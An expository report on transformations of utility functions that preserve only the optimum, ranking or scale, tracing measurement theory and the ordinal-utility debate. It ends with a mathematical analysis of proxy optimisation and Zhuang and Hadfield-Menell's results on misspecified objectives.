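# Max-preserving transformations of utility functions: when only the location of the optimum matters

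## Utility functions and what their numbers mean

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. Economists use utility functions to describe what people prefer, and philosophers use them to describe what is good, morally or in some other respect. The numbers are partly a matter of convention, and how far they can change depends on what we use them for. They can change only a little if we want to predict how someone will gamble, but much more if we only want to identify the best attainable state, because the other numbers then only have to stay below the highest. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) calls a change of numbers a "max-preserving transformation" if it keeps the same states at the top, whatever it does to the rest.

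A state, in this vocabulary, is a complete way the world could be. "Alice moves to Lisbon" does not describe a state, since it leaves open what the rent is, whether Alice likes the new job and everything else that bears on how good the move would be. A state settles all of that. (Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, used the word for facts that a decision-maker is unsure about and cannot change. In the model that Neth studies, by contrast, optimising changes the state.)

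With limited money and time, a person cannot bring about most states. The states they can bring about make up the feasible set, S. A utility function u gives every state s, feasible or not, a number u(s). The maximisers of u are the feasible states with the highest number, and mathematicians write argmax for the set of maximisers. This set often holds exactly one state, but several can tie. It can also be empty. For example, if Alice prefers more money to less and can have any sum below $100, including any fraction of a cent, but not $100 itself, then for every sum she could have there is a larger one, so no state is best.

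A transformation replaces u with another function v on the same states. v may be computed from u by a formula, such as "double every number", or it may simply be a new list of numbers.

### Which facts survive a change of scale

Temperature raises the same issue. Fahrenheit and centigrade differ in the size of a degree and in where zero falls, and neither choice reflects anything about the weather. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) work out what this means for two statements about daily maximum temperatures.

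The first statement is that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. This is true in Fahrenheit if today's maximum is 110 and yesterday's was 100. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, so the ratio is 1.15 and the statement is false. The second statement is that the change from yesterday to today is 0.95 times the change from today to tomorrow. If the three Fahrenheit maximums are 60, 79 and 99, the changes are 19 and 20 degrees, and their ratio is 0.95. In Celsius, the changes are 10.56 and 11.11 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95.

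Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if it keeps the same truth value under every admissible change of scale. A feature that stays the same under all these changes is invariant. If Fahrenheit were the correct scale, and the ratio of 1.10 therefore a real fact about the two days, a meteorological experiment should be able to tell Fahrenheit from centigrade. Suppes and Zinnes take the absurdity of any such experiment as direct evidence that the choice of scale is arbitrary. In a footnote, they allow that invariance may be only a necessary condition for meaning, not a sufficient one. For utility, the necessary condition is enough to show which uses of the numbers are illegitimate.

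The test applies to whole claims, so a claim that involves adding temperatures may pass or fail. The claim that two days' maxima add up to more than a third day's fails. It is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, but moving the zero by one degree turns them into 0, 1 and 1, which makes it false. The claim that January's average maximum is higher than February's passes, because it survives every change of unit and zero, even though calculating an average requires addition. This matters below because the value of a gamble is also a kind of average.

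In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classifies scales by which changes to their values are admissible. He proposed this after a British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and had failed to agree. A ratio scale permits only multiplying every value by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet. An interval scale, such as ordinary temperature or calendar dates, also permits adding a constant, which moves the zero. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, permits any change that keeps the order. A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, so any two can be swapped. The more changes a scale permits, the less information its numbers carry. The item at the median of a group stays at the median under any change that keeps the order, but an item at the mean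 is sure to stay there only if the change has the form ax + b.

### One set of states, four sets of numbers

Take four feasible states, A to D, with utilities 10, 7, 4 and 0.

| Function | A | B | C | D | What is left of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | everything |
| 2u + 5 | 25 | 19 | 13 | 5 | ratios of differences, order, winner |
| u squared | 100 | 49 | 16 | 0 | order, winner |
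| a new list | 10 | 0 | 3 | 9 | winner |

From A to D, the utilities fall by 3, 3 and 4 in the first row and by 6, 6 and 8 in the second. The ratios between these differences are the same in both rows, because the added 5 cancels when one utility is subtracted from another, and the factor 2 cancels when one difference is divided by another. Ratios of the utilities themselves change. A has two and a half times the utility of C in the first row, but slightly less than twice as much in the second. A change of the form au + b, with a greater than 0, is a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example, with a = 1.8 and b = 32.

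Squaring changes the steps to 51, 33 and 16, so the drop from C to D, which was the largest, becomes the smallest. Someone comparing losses would conclude from the first row that falling from C to D is worse than falling from A to B, but would conclude the opposite from the third row. Squaring is still order-preserving here, meaning that it keeps the ranking and any ties, but only because no utility in the example is negative. A fifth state with utility −12 would rank last under u but first after squaring, with a value of 144. Under a test that Stevens used, a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values.

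The last row follows no formula. D has risen from worst to second best and B has fallen from second to last, but A still has the highest number, so the change is max-preserving. None of Stevens's scale types allows exactly the max-preserving changes. An ordinal scale is too strict because it preserves the whole ranking. A nominal scale is too loose because it would allow A and D to swap numbers, which would make D the winner. It is also too strict because it never gives two different classes the same number, which rules out (10, 2, 2, 2) even though A still wins.

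### From measurable utility to order, and back to a scale

Economists have disagreed for about 150 years over which of these rows are equivalent. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* summarises the usual story. From about 1870, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger, Léon Walras and the other early marginalists, who rebuilt economics around the value of one more unit of a good, treated utility as cardinally measurable. Between Vilfredo Pareto's work around 1900 and John Hicks's *Value and Capital* in 1939, economists replaced this view with an ordinal approach, in which only the ranking matters.

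The historian Ivan Moscati disputes the first half, for reasons Lenfant explains in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of Moscati's book on the subject. According to Moscati, the early marginalists took measuring to mean finding how many times a unit goes into the thing measured, as with length, which gives a ratio scale. "Cardinal" utility in today's sense is weaker, since it permits any positive affine transformation. On the older view, the second row of the table would misdescribe the states in the first row, because it changes how many times C's utility goes into A's.

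Pareto made preference the basic notion. According to *Ordinal Utility*, a chapter on this period, utility became a numerical index of preference, and any index that puts the options in the right order is as good as any other. The first three rows therefore record the same ranking. Similarly, in an open-access textbook on game theory, Bonanno (2015) calls U an ordinal utility function for a ranking if U is higher for one outcome than for another exactly when the first is better, and equal exactly when the two are equally good. On its own, "the utility of Mexican food is 10" conveys nothing. If Alice's utility is 10 for Mexican food and 5 for Japanese food, it follows only that she prefers Mexican, not that she likes it twice as much, because 100 and −25 would have recorded the same preference.

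Pareto did not hold to this consistently. Lenfant notes that Pareto also supposed people could compare transitions, judging, for example, that going from A to B is twice as preferable as going from B to C. That is a claim about ratios of utility differences, which squaring does not preserve. According to Moscati's *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, the modern notion of cardinal utility grew out of the debate over this idea, which was most intense between 1934 and 1938. If Moscati is right, cardinal utility was a product of the ordinal movement and not the doctrine it overthrew.

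The best-known statement of the ordinal position in English came in those same years. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, began what Baumol (1972), in *John R. Hicks' Contribution to Economics*, calls a "famous pair of articles", written without knowledge of important earlier work by Eugen Slutsky. Hicks and Allen gave up marginal utility along with measurability. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, written from the standpoint of a school that wanted to keep an ordinal version of marginal utility, criticizes them for this. Marginal utility is a difference between two utilities, and the law that it diminishes is a claim about which differences are larger. An order-preserving change can reverse that claim, as the table shows. Ordinalists worked instead with indifference curves, lines that join combinations of goods a person finds equally good.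 These curves stay where they are under any order-preserving change, because combinations with equal utility still have equal utility afterward. The economist David Friedman, who argues against the ordinal programme, grants in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* that Hicks showed an ordering could do everything economists had been doing with utility numbers.

An ordering alone was not enough to handle risk. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which give various outcomes with stated probabilities. They valued a lottery by its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone must choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and D. B is worth more than the coin flip by the first row of the table (7 against 5) and by the second (19 against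 15). By the third row, which squares the utilities in the first, the coin flip is worth more (50 against 49). The first and third rows imply the same choice between any two certain states but different choices here, so a person's choices between gambles can show which row is right.

The same idea gives a way to measure utility. We set A at 10 and D at 0 by convention, just as 0 and 100 are assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water. We then offer the person a lottery that gives A with probability p and D otherwise, and adjust p until the lottery seems exactly as good to them as having B for certain. The lottery is worth 10p, so if the person settles on p = 0.7, the utility of B is 7. An answer of 0.49 would have supported the squares. The person's choices determine every utility except the two we fixed, and changing those two only replaces u with au + b. In a passage that Lenfant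 quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that this restricts the permitted transformations exactly as much as Pareto's comparison of transitions would have.

The result assumes that the person's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms. The contested one was the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference between them. Paul Samuelson thought it arbitrary at first but later accepted it. Maurice Allais did not accept it, and at a 1952 conference in Paris he argued for a model in which probabilities and outcomes interact in more complicated ways. Economists also asked whether the recovered numbers measure anything in the mind. Most of those in Lenfant's account ended up treating the numbers as instruments for predicting choices. That seems the safer reading, since the procedure uses only choices,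 and it is enough to give differences in utility a definite use.

The amount of structure a utility function needs therefore depends on its use. Choices between gambles need a scale, while choices between options with certain outcomes need only an order. Some uses need less than an order. A person may be unable to rank most of the ways a city or a life could go, or may doubt that any such ranking exists, and still hold that some attainable state would be best. Neth's definition captures this commitment by calling v a max-preserving transformation of u if both have the same set of maximisers (argmax) on S. The first and last rows of the table are then equivalent, even though they rank every pair of states that does not include A differently. This leaves open what can be said about which choices are good when only the best state is settled.

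## Which choices each kind of transformation preserves

Suppose one person maximises u and another maximises v. Whether they choose alike depends on the menus, or sets of options, they face. If they face only the feasible set, v must have the same optimum as u but can rank the other states in any way, so v can be any max-preserving transformation of u. If they must also choose alike from every pair of states, v must rank all states as u does, which makes it an order-preserving transformation. If they must choose alike from every pair of lotteries, v can differ from u only in its unit and zero, which makes it a positive affine transformation.

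Here argmax(u, M) is the set of maximisers of u on a menu M. A transformation v of u is max-preserving if argmax(v, S) = argmax(u, S). It is order-preserving if, for all states x and y, v(x) ≥ v(y) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). It is positive affine if v = au + b, with a > 0.

Every positive affine transformation is order-preserving, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant keeps every inequality. Every order-preserving transformation is max-preserving, on S and on any other menu, because whether x is a maximiser depends only on how x compares with the other options. The squared utilities and the new list in the earlier table show that neither statement holds in reverse.

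The wider the class of transformations, the harder it is for a condition on utility to be invariant under it. A condition that is invariant under all max-preserving transformations is also invariant under the other two kinds. Someone can then accept the condition without believing that differences in utility, or even rankings of states, are real. Neth compares conditions on true utility by how much realism about utility each one requires.

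### Agreement on every pair of states

On the menu {x, y}, x maximises u exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), and maximises v exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y). If u and v have the same maximisers on every two-state menu, the two inequalities hold in the same cases, so v preserves the order of u. Two states that tie under u also tie under v, because both maximise u on their menu and so both must maximise v.

If u and v have the same maximisers on every pair of states, then v preserves the order of u, so the two also have the same maximisers on every larger menu. Ten states form 1,013 menus with at least two members, and agreement on the 45 pairs guarantees agreement on the other 968.

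Revealed preference theory studies the same connection starting from behaviour. It takes a choice rule, which lists the option or options a person chooses from each menu, and looks for a ranking that could explain those choices. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, follows Kenneth Arrow in this set-up. The guiding principle is that someone who chooses x when y was available likes x at least as much as y, an idea Border tentatively traces to Samuelson.

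Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who ever chooses x while y is available never chooses y and rejects x from a menu that contains both. If the set of options is finite and the choice rule applies to every menu, a complete and transitive ranking explains all the choices if and only if they satisfy this axiom. Choices from two-element menus then reveal the ranking. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, cites Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971) for this basic result.

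According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, the weak axiom is equivalent to two simpler conditions if the choice rule covers all menus of up to three options. Lecture slides from Columbia University define both conditions. Condition α requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. Condition β requires that if a person chooses both x and y from a menu, they choose both or neither when options are added. Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function satisfies both conditions, because an option with the highest utility still has the highest utility after others are removed, and two options with equal utility are either both chosen or both rejected.

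Real choosers may satisfy neither, and then their choices from pairs do not determine their choices from larger menus. In one of Schenone's examples, a shopper takes apples over bananas, kiwis and dates in pairwise choices, and takes bananas and kiwis over dates, but chooses apples and dates when all four are on offer. Schenone also recalls Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's example of a diner who prefers chicken to steak tartare, but takes the steak if the restaurant also serves frog legs, a sign that the kitchen is good. Both examples violate α. So two utility functions that agree on every pair also agree on every menu, but a person can agree with a utility function on every pair and still choose differently from a larger menu.

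Schenone's traveller violates β instead. The traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. Offered all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea but not Brussels. No utility function fits these choices, because Korea would need the same utility as both cities, while Amsterdam would need a higher utility than Brussels.

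Perhaps the traveller cannot compare Korea with the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes testing for this by adding a small bonus to one of two options when a person would accept either. If the person values the options equally, they should now prefer the one with the bonus. If they cannot compare the options, they may still accept either. The test is controversial because it makes assumptions about how the person values the bonus.

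The traveller's choices do fit a binary relation, though not a ranking. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, credit Sen with showing that choices fit some binary relation exactly when they satisfy conditions α and γ. Condition γ requires that a person who chooses the same option from two menus also chooses it from the two combined. The choices in Border's example, x over y, y over z and z over x, also fit a relation but no ranking.

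A utility function can still correctly represent the traveller's choices from the full menu. If Amsterdam and Korea have utility 1 and Brussels has 0, the maximisers on that menu are the places the traveller would accept. The function is wrong about the choice between Brussels and Korea, but that does not matter if the traveller will only ever face the full menu. Max-preserving transformations are suited to this situation.

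### Agreement on every pair of lotteries

Two functions can rank all states alike and still differ on a gamble, as u and its square did on the coin flip between A and D. For example, let u assign 1, 0.6 and 0 to a best, a middle and a worst state, and let v assign them 1, 0.4 and 0. A fair gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions, so the middle state for certain is better under u and the gamble is better under v. The same is true whenever the gamble gives the best state a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Under both functions, the middle state is better if that probability is below 0.4, and the gamble is better if it is above 0.6.

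Only positive affine transformations rule out all such disagreements. This is the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. It is easy to show that these transformations do rule them out. If v = au + b with a > 0, the expected value of v for any lottery is a times the expected value of u, plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The lottery with the higher expected value of u therefore also has the higher expected value of v.

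For the other direction, suppose u and v have the same maximisers on every pair of lotteries. A state for certain counts as a lottery, so u and v rank the states alike. If all states tie under u, they all tie under v, and v is just u plus a constant. Otherwise, let t be a best state, w a worst state and x any state, and define

p = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(t) − u(w)).

This number lies between 0 and 1. A lottery that gives t with probability p and w otherwise has expected utility

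pu(t) + (1 − p)u(w) = u(w) + p(u(t) − u(w)) = u(x),

so it is exactly as good as x under u. Both options are then maximisers of u on the menu that contains just the two of them. Both must also be maximisers of v, so

v(x) = v(w) + p(v(t) − v(w)).

Putting in the formula for p gives

v(x) = au(x) + b, with a = (v(t) − v(w)) / (u(t) − u(w)) and b = v(w) − au(w).

Neither a nor b depends on x, so the formula covers every state, and a is positive because t is better than w under both functions.

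Bonanno uses the same gamble in a proof by contradiction. Bonanno rescales both functions so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0, then supposes that they still differ on some outcome, as in the example, where the middle outcome has utility 0.6 under u and 0.4 under v. A gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome would be exactly as good as the middle outcome under u but better under v, so the two functions could not represent the same preferences.

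An infinite set of states may have no best or worst member. The direct proof still works with a small extension, worked out here, as long as some state t is better than some state w. If x is better than both, we find the gamble between x and w that is exactly as good as t. If x is worse than both, we find the gamble between t and x that is exactly as good as w. In both cases, the algebra leads to the same a and b.

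The number p is a ratio of utility differences, so positive affine transformations never change it. Because of this, one choice between lotteries can settle another. In an example of Bonanno's, Susan prefers a 25% chance of outcome 2, with outcome 3 otherwise, to a 20% chance of outcome 1, with outcome 3 otherwise. In terms of utilities,

0.25u₂ + 0.75u₃ > 0.2u₁ + 0.8u₃, and so u₂ > 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₃.

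Susan must therefore also prefer outcome 2 for certain to an 80% chance of outcome 1 and a 20% chance of outcome 3. If outcome 1 is the best and outcome 3 the worst, both preferences are equivalent to p being above 0.8 for outcome 2. An order-preserving transformation could move p below 0.8 and reverse both preferences.

The proof needs very few of the infinitely many pairs of lotteries. Once we know the ranking, one gamble for each state ranked between the best and the worst is enough. Bonanno notes that we can recover a person's utilities for m outcomes with at most m − 1 questions, the first about the ranking and each of the others about one value of p.

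### Agreement on the feasible set alone

If u and v only have to agree on which state in S is best, v has much more freedom. Suppose S contains ten states and u has no ties. Of the 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings of these states, an order-preserving transformation can produce only one. A max-preserving transformation can produce any of the 9! = 362,880 that keep the same state on top. If the other nine may also tie with one another, the number rises to 7,087,261. v may rank infeasible states anywhere, even above every feasible one.

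Even so, u and v agree on many menus besides S. Suppose T is a smaller menu drawn from S that contains at least one of S's maximisers. The highest utility on T is then the same as on S, so T's maximisers are those of S that remain in T. This is true of both u and v, and they have the same maximisers on S, so they also agree on T. By this argument, worked out here, u and v agree on every menu that contains the best of the ten states. That covers 511 of the 1,013 menus with at least two members.

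Two utility functions with the same best state can disagree about which state is best once that state is removed or a new one is added. The table shows this for u = (10, 7, 4, 0) and v = (10, 0, 3, 9) on the states A to D. The added state, E, has utility 8 under u and 12 under v.

| Menu | Best under u | Best under v |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | A |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C, D | B | D |
| A, B, C, D, E | A | E |

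Losing A does the most damage in this example, because the best remaining state under v is the worst under u. When S gains a state, u and v still agree only if both rank it the same way against the old best state (better, worse or equal), which their agreement on S gives no reason to expect.

A claim that v is max-preserving should therefore specify a feasible set. Neth's theorems hold the feasible set fixed while utility varies, which is reasonable when the question is how much of the utility function is real. But a new technology or a budget cut changes which states are feasible, and two functions that were maximized at the same states before may then be maximized at different ones. Designers of reward functions face the same problem when an environment changes.

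If S is finite and a person can choose any lottery over its states, including each state for certain, then u and v agree on the best lotteries. Expected utility is a weighted average, so it reaches the highest utility in S exactly when all the probability falls on maximisers, and u and v have the same maximisers. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves the corresponding fact for players who randomise over their strategies. The functions (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0) led to different choices earlier because the best state was not available for certain.

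### One utility function or all of them

A max-preserving v need not be a function of u. If u is (10, 7, 7, 0), then (10, 2, 9, 5) is a max-preserving transformation, but no function maps 7 to both 2 and 9. An order-preserving v always has the form f(u), because states with equal values of u also have equal values of v, and f is strictly increasing on the values that u takes.

The choice of f is much more limited when it must be made before u is known. Suppose f must preserve the maximisers of every possible u on some set S with at least two states. For any two numbers r > s, let u be r at one state and s at all the others. That state is the only maximiser of u, so it must be the only maximiser of f(u), which means that f(r) > f(s). Since this holds for all r > s, f must be strictly increasing. Conversely, every strictly increasing f preserves the whole order and therefore the maximisers.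 This proof was also worked out for this report.

If four states have utilities 10, 7, 4 and 0, a function that maps these values to 10, 0, 3 and 9 preserves the maximiser of this u. But if the states had utilities 7, 4, 4 and 0, the same function would give 0, 3, 3 and 9, which ranks the worst state highest. So anyone who rescales utilities without knowing which state is best has to preserve the order of all possible values, even if they only care about the best state.

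Using a different function for each state would not help. If u assigns the same number z to every state, then every state is a maximiser, so all the functions must map z to the same number. Since z could be any number, the functions are identical. This argument is adapted from one Tewolde makes about games. Tewolde's main result is that a transformation that preserves a player's best responses in every game must be positive affine, not just strictly increasing. Games require this stronger condition because players average their payoffs over what their opponents might do.

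Lotteries involve the same kind of averaging for a single person. If f preserves the maximisers of every u on all pairs of lotteries, then by the uniqueness result the points on its graph at any three values that u might take lie on a straight line, so the whole graph is a straight line.

### Ties and the strict monotonic class

Neth also uses strict monotonic transformations, a slightly wider class than the order-preserving ones. A strict monotonic transformation of u is any v such that u(x) > u(y) implies v(x) > v(y), so v may separate states that tie under u. For example, replacing (5, 5, 0) with (6, 5, 0) is strict monotonic, but it is not order-preserving or max-preserving, because the second state is no longer a maximiser.

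The class does guarantee that every maximiser of v on S is also a maximiser of u. If a feasible y does not maximise u, some feasible x has u(x) > u(y). Then v(x) > v(y), so y does not maximise v either. When u has exactly one maximiser, v is also higher there than at every other feasible state, so the transformation is max-preserving. When u has no maximiser, neither does v.

If u has several maximisers, v may keep only some of them, and may keep none if S is infinite. In the earlier example, Alice can have any sum below $100 but not $100 itself. If she does not care how much money she gets, every such sum maximises u. If v breaks these ties in favour of more money, v has no maximiser.

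Unlike the other transformations, a strict monotonic one may not be strict monotonic in reverse. Going from (6, 5, 0) back to (5, 5, 0) erases a strict preference, which violates the definition. The wider class is still useful because a condition that holds after every strict monotonic transformation also holds after every order-preserving one and after ties are broken.

Someone who needs only one best state can maximise v instead of u, even if some maximisers of u are lost, as long as at least one is left. This works because every maximiser of v is also a maximiser of u. For the same reason, any property shared by all maximisers of u is shared by all maximisers of v. But a property that only some maximisers of u have may not hold for any maximiser of v, since the states with that property may be the ones that were lost.

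Everyday choices seldom show which states tie. Border imagines eating a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday at the same cafeteria. These could be three choices from one menu, in which case all three dishes are maximisers, or a single choice of a varied week.

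## Maximising a proxy, and a condition that depends on utility levels

A university department that cares about good research but counts publications is maximising a proxy utility instead of its true utility. Neth examines several conditions under which this does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is the source of the most numerical condition and of the model behind all of them. The paper is about a designer who cannot list everything they want from an AI system, but the mathematics applies equally to the department.

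### The model

A state is a list of n numbers, one for each feature of the world that affects how good things are. For the department, one feature might be the number of papers and another their average significance. Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ. A cost function c represents limited resources, and a state s is feasible if c(s) ≤ 0 and every feature is at or above its lower bound.

True utility u depends on all n features. The proxy depends on only some of them, and the rest are called the unmentioned features. True utility, the proxy and the cost function are all continuous and strictly increasing in every feature they depend on, so more of any feature raises both true utility and cost.

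Optimisation is a sequence of feasible states along which the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model does not specify the sequence's route or speed.

In a footnote, Neth infers that some feasible state always maximises the proxy, because the feasible set is closed and bounded. But an increasing cost function does not guarantee that the set is bounded. If each further unit of a feature costs half as much as the one before, the total cost stays below twice that of the first unit. A budget of that size therefore allows any amount of the feature, and a proxy that increases with the feature has no maximum. The feasible set is bounded if, for each feature, some amount exceeds the budget even when all the others are at their lower bounds. The examples below with fixed lower bounds all meet this condition.

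### Why unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds

Suppose the sequence converges to a feasible state s. Since the proxy is continuous, s maximises it on the feasible set. Suppose some unmentioned feature k is still above its lower bound at s.

Lowering k slightly, without crossing its lower bound, leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k, but brings the cost below zero. Since cost is continuous, we can then raise some mentioned feature a little and stay within the budget. That raises the proxy above its value at s, which contradicts the assumption that s maximises it. So every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound at s.

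The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the effect informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system optimising only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the theorem this always happens, because cost is assumed to be strictly increasing. One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained in the published reviews (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020) that such assumptions were "doing a lot of work".

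In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a platform cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the cost, which is the sum of their squares, can be at most 100. Below zero, this cost falls as an attribute rises. If diversity and well-being could fall to −5, maximising revenue plus engagement would still leave both at 0, because negative values use up budget just as positive ones do. The theorem therefore covers this example only if no lower bound is below zero.

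The proof does not use true utility, so the result also holds when true utility does not increase in what the proxy measures. In a case Neth describes, we care only about x but maximise y, because the two are usually correlated. Maximising y then drives x to its lower bound, and the correlation disappears. The proof also does not depend on the proxy's scale, because it concerns only the states that maximise the proxy. The same features therefore end up at their lower bounds after any max-preserving transformation of the proxy.

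None of this shows that maximising the proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that the resulting state "may not even be suboptimal". For example, suppose x + y can be at most 5, neither feature can be negative, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy gives (0, 5), with x at its lower bound. This is also the best feasible state, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and counts equally towards the limit of 5. Even when maximising the proxy misses the best state, it may reach a better state than the current one. The theorem also concerns only the limit of the sequence, so a short period of optimisation may end long before any unmentioned feature is near its bound.

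### A two-feature example

Neth's main example has two features, say happiness x and beauty y. A state is feasible if x and y are non-negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure.

The cost function is symmetric in the two features, and each further unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last, so the best state divides the budget equally. Then 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy sets y to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true utility are both about 4.25.

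The model does not specify the route from (3, 3), but a natural one is to spend the unused budget on x and then trade y for x.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True utility | y given up per small unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 19, if y could fall further |

Once the budget is spent, the last column is 2ˣ/2ʸ, the ratio of the two marginal costs. True utility rises while some of the budget is unspent. After that, each additional unit of x requires giving up more than one unit of y, and true utility falls. Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for this pattern, in which the proxy keeps rising but true utility eventually falls.

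A proxy can lead to the same outcome without leaving out a feature. Neth mentions proxies that depend on every feature but weigh them wrongly, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study these as "tradeoff proxies" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In the example, the proxy 4x + y has its maximum at (4, 2), where the exchange rate of 4 matches the ratio of its weights. The proxy 19x + y gives beauty some weight, but has its maximum at the same corner as the proxy x.

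Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy is sure to push true utility to a given level or lower if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility that low. On this frontier, no feature can rise unless another falls. Here the frontier is the curve between the two corners, and its worst points have a true utility of 4.25, so no tradeoff proxy can do worse than the proxy x. Their result concerns whether a bad proxy exists, and they stress that it doesn't give the probability of ending up with one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, by contrast, covers every proxy that omits a feature.

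### Compactness

Their theorem assumes a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every number r, the set of states with u(s) ≥ r and c(s) ≤ 0 must be compact, which for lists of real numbers means closed and bounded. These sets are always closed in the model because u and c are continuous, so they only need to be bounded. Every state far enough from the origin must therefore have either c(s) > 0 or utility below r. The definition leaves out the lower bounds on features, so it also covers states with features below those bounds.

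The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition. The budget keeps each feature below log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32. If x + y must also be at least r, neither feature can be below r − 4.32, so the set is bounded.

Compactness fails in the earlier case, where x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Along the line x + 2y = 4, y can rise without limit while x and x + y fall and utility stays at 4. Maximising y is harmless here. It gives utility 10 − bₓ, where bₓ is the lower bound on x, so lowering that bound even helps. But maximising x gives utility 5 plus the lower bound on y, which falls as that bound is lowered. A failure of Compactness therefore rules out harm from some proxies but not from all.

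Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee of loss. Under the guarantee, for any proxy, any utility level r and any unmentioned feature k, there is a threshold B such that, if k's lower bound is below B, maximising the proxy eventually takes true utility to r or lower and keeps it there. (Neth restates this with "some unmentioned feature" in place of "any", which is a weaker guarantee.)

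The proof that Compactness implies loss is similar to the one above. Fix the proxy, r, k and the lower bounds of all the other features. Let Ξ be the set of states that have utility at least r and meet every feasibility constraint except k's lower bound. By Compactness, Ξ is closed and bounded. If Ξ is empty, every feasible state has utility below r. Otherwise the proxy, which is continuous, reaches a maximum on Ξ at some state s*.

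Suppose we lower k slightly from its value at s* and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned feature. The new state has a higher proxy value than s*, and it is feasible if k's lower bound is low enough. The highest feasible value of the proxy is then greater than its value at s*. But no feasible state with utility r or more has a higher proxy value than s*, so once the optimisation passes that value, every state it reaches has utility below r.

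In the example, take r = 4 and the proxy x (happiness). The state in Ξ with the most happiness is about (4.26, −0.26), so the threshold for beauty is about −0.26. If beauty can fall to −10, maximising happiness gives a true utility of about −5.68, and if it can fall to −100, about −95.68. Happiness would stay below 4.32 however far beauty fell, so it would gain less than 0.08 over its value of 4.25 at beauty 0.

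For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that Compactness fails and construct a proxy that can approach its highest value while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level. The referee thought the equivalence close to a tautology, since optimisation can avoid unlimited loss only if it can continue for ever without such loss. That seems right about the intuition, but the theorem also shows that the result holds for any form of proxy that omits a feature.

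Another of their results gives a more recognisable sufficient condition, which the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, paraphrases in terms of diminishing returns. Each feature's cost and contribution to utility are independent of the other features, a unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed positive amount, and the marginal returns shrink towards zero as the feature grows. This condition is not necessary. In the happiness and beauty example, a further unit of beauty costs almost nothing when beauty is already very low, yet Compactness holds.

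### Two objections

Neth's first objection is that Compactness does not imply any actual loss. If the example starts at (2, 2), the true utility is 4, and maximising happiness leads to (4.25, 0), which is slightly better. Compactness holds, but the theorem guarantees a result worse than the start only if beauty could fall below about −0.26, and it cannot fall below 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this proviso in the theorem but drop it when they write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal "arbitrarily worse off". With fixed lower bounds, the loss is limited, because u increases in every feature and so no feasible state is worse than one with every feature at its lower bound. The theorem shows only that the loss has no limit across a family of problems whose lower bounds keep decreasing. In their platform example, the loss is limited however low the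 bounds are, because four numbers whose squares add up to at most 100 cannot add up to less than −20.

The second objection is that Compactness rules out too much, because no utility function that is bounded below satisfies it. If u never falls below some number r, then every affordable state has utility at least r, so the set in the definition is the set of all affordable states. That set is unbounded, because lowering a feature never makes a state unaffordable.

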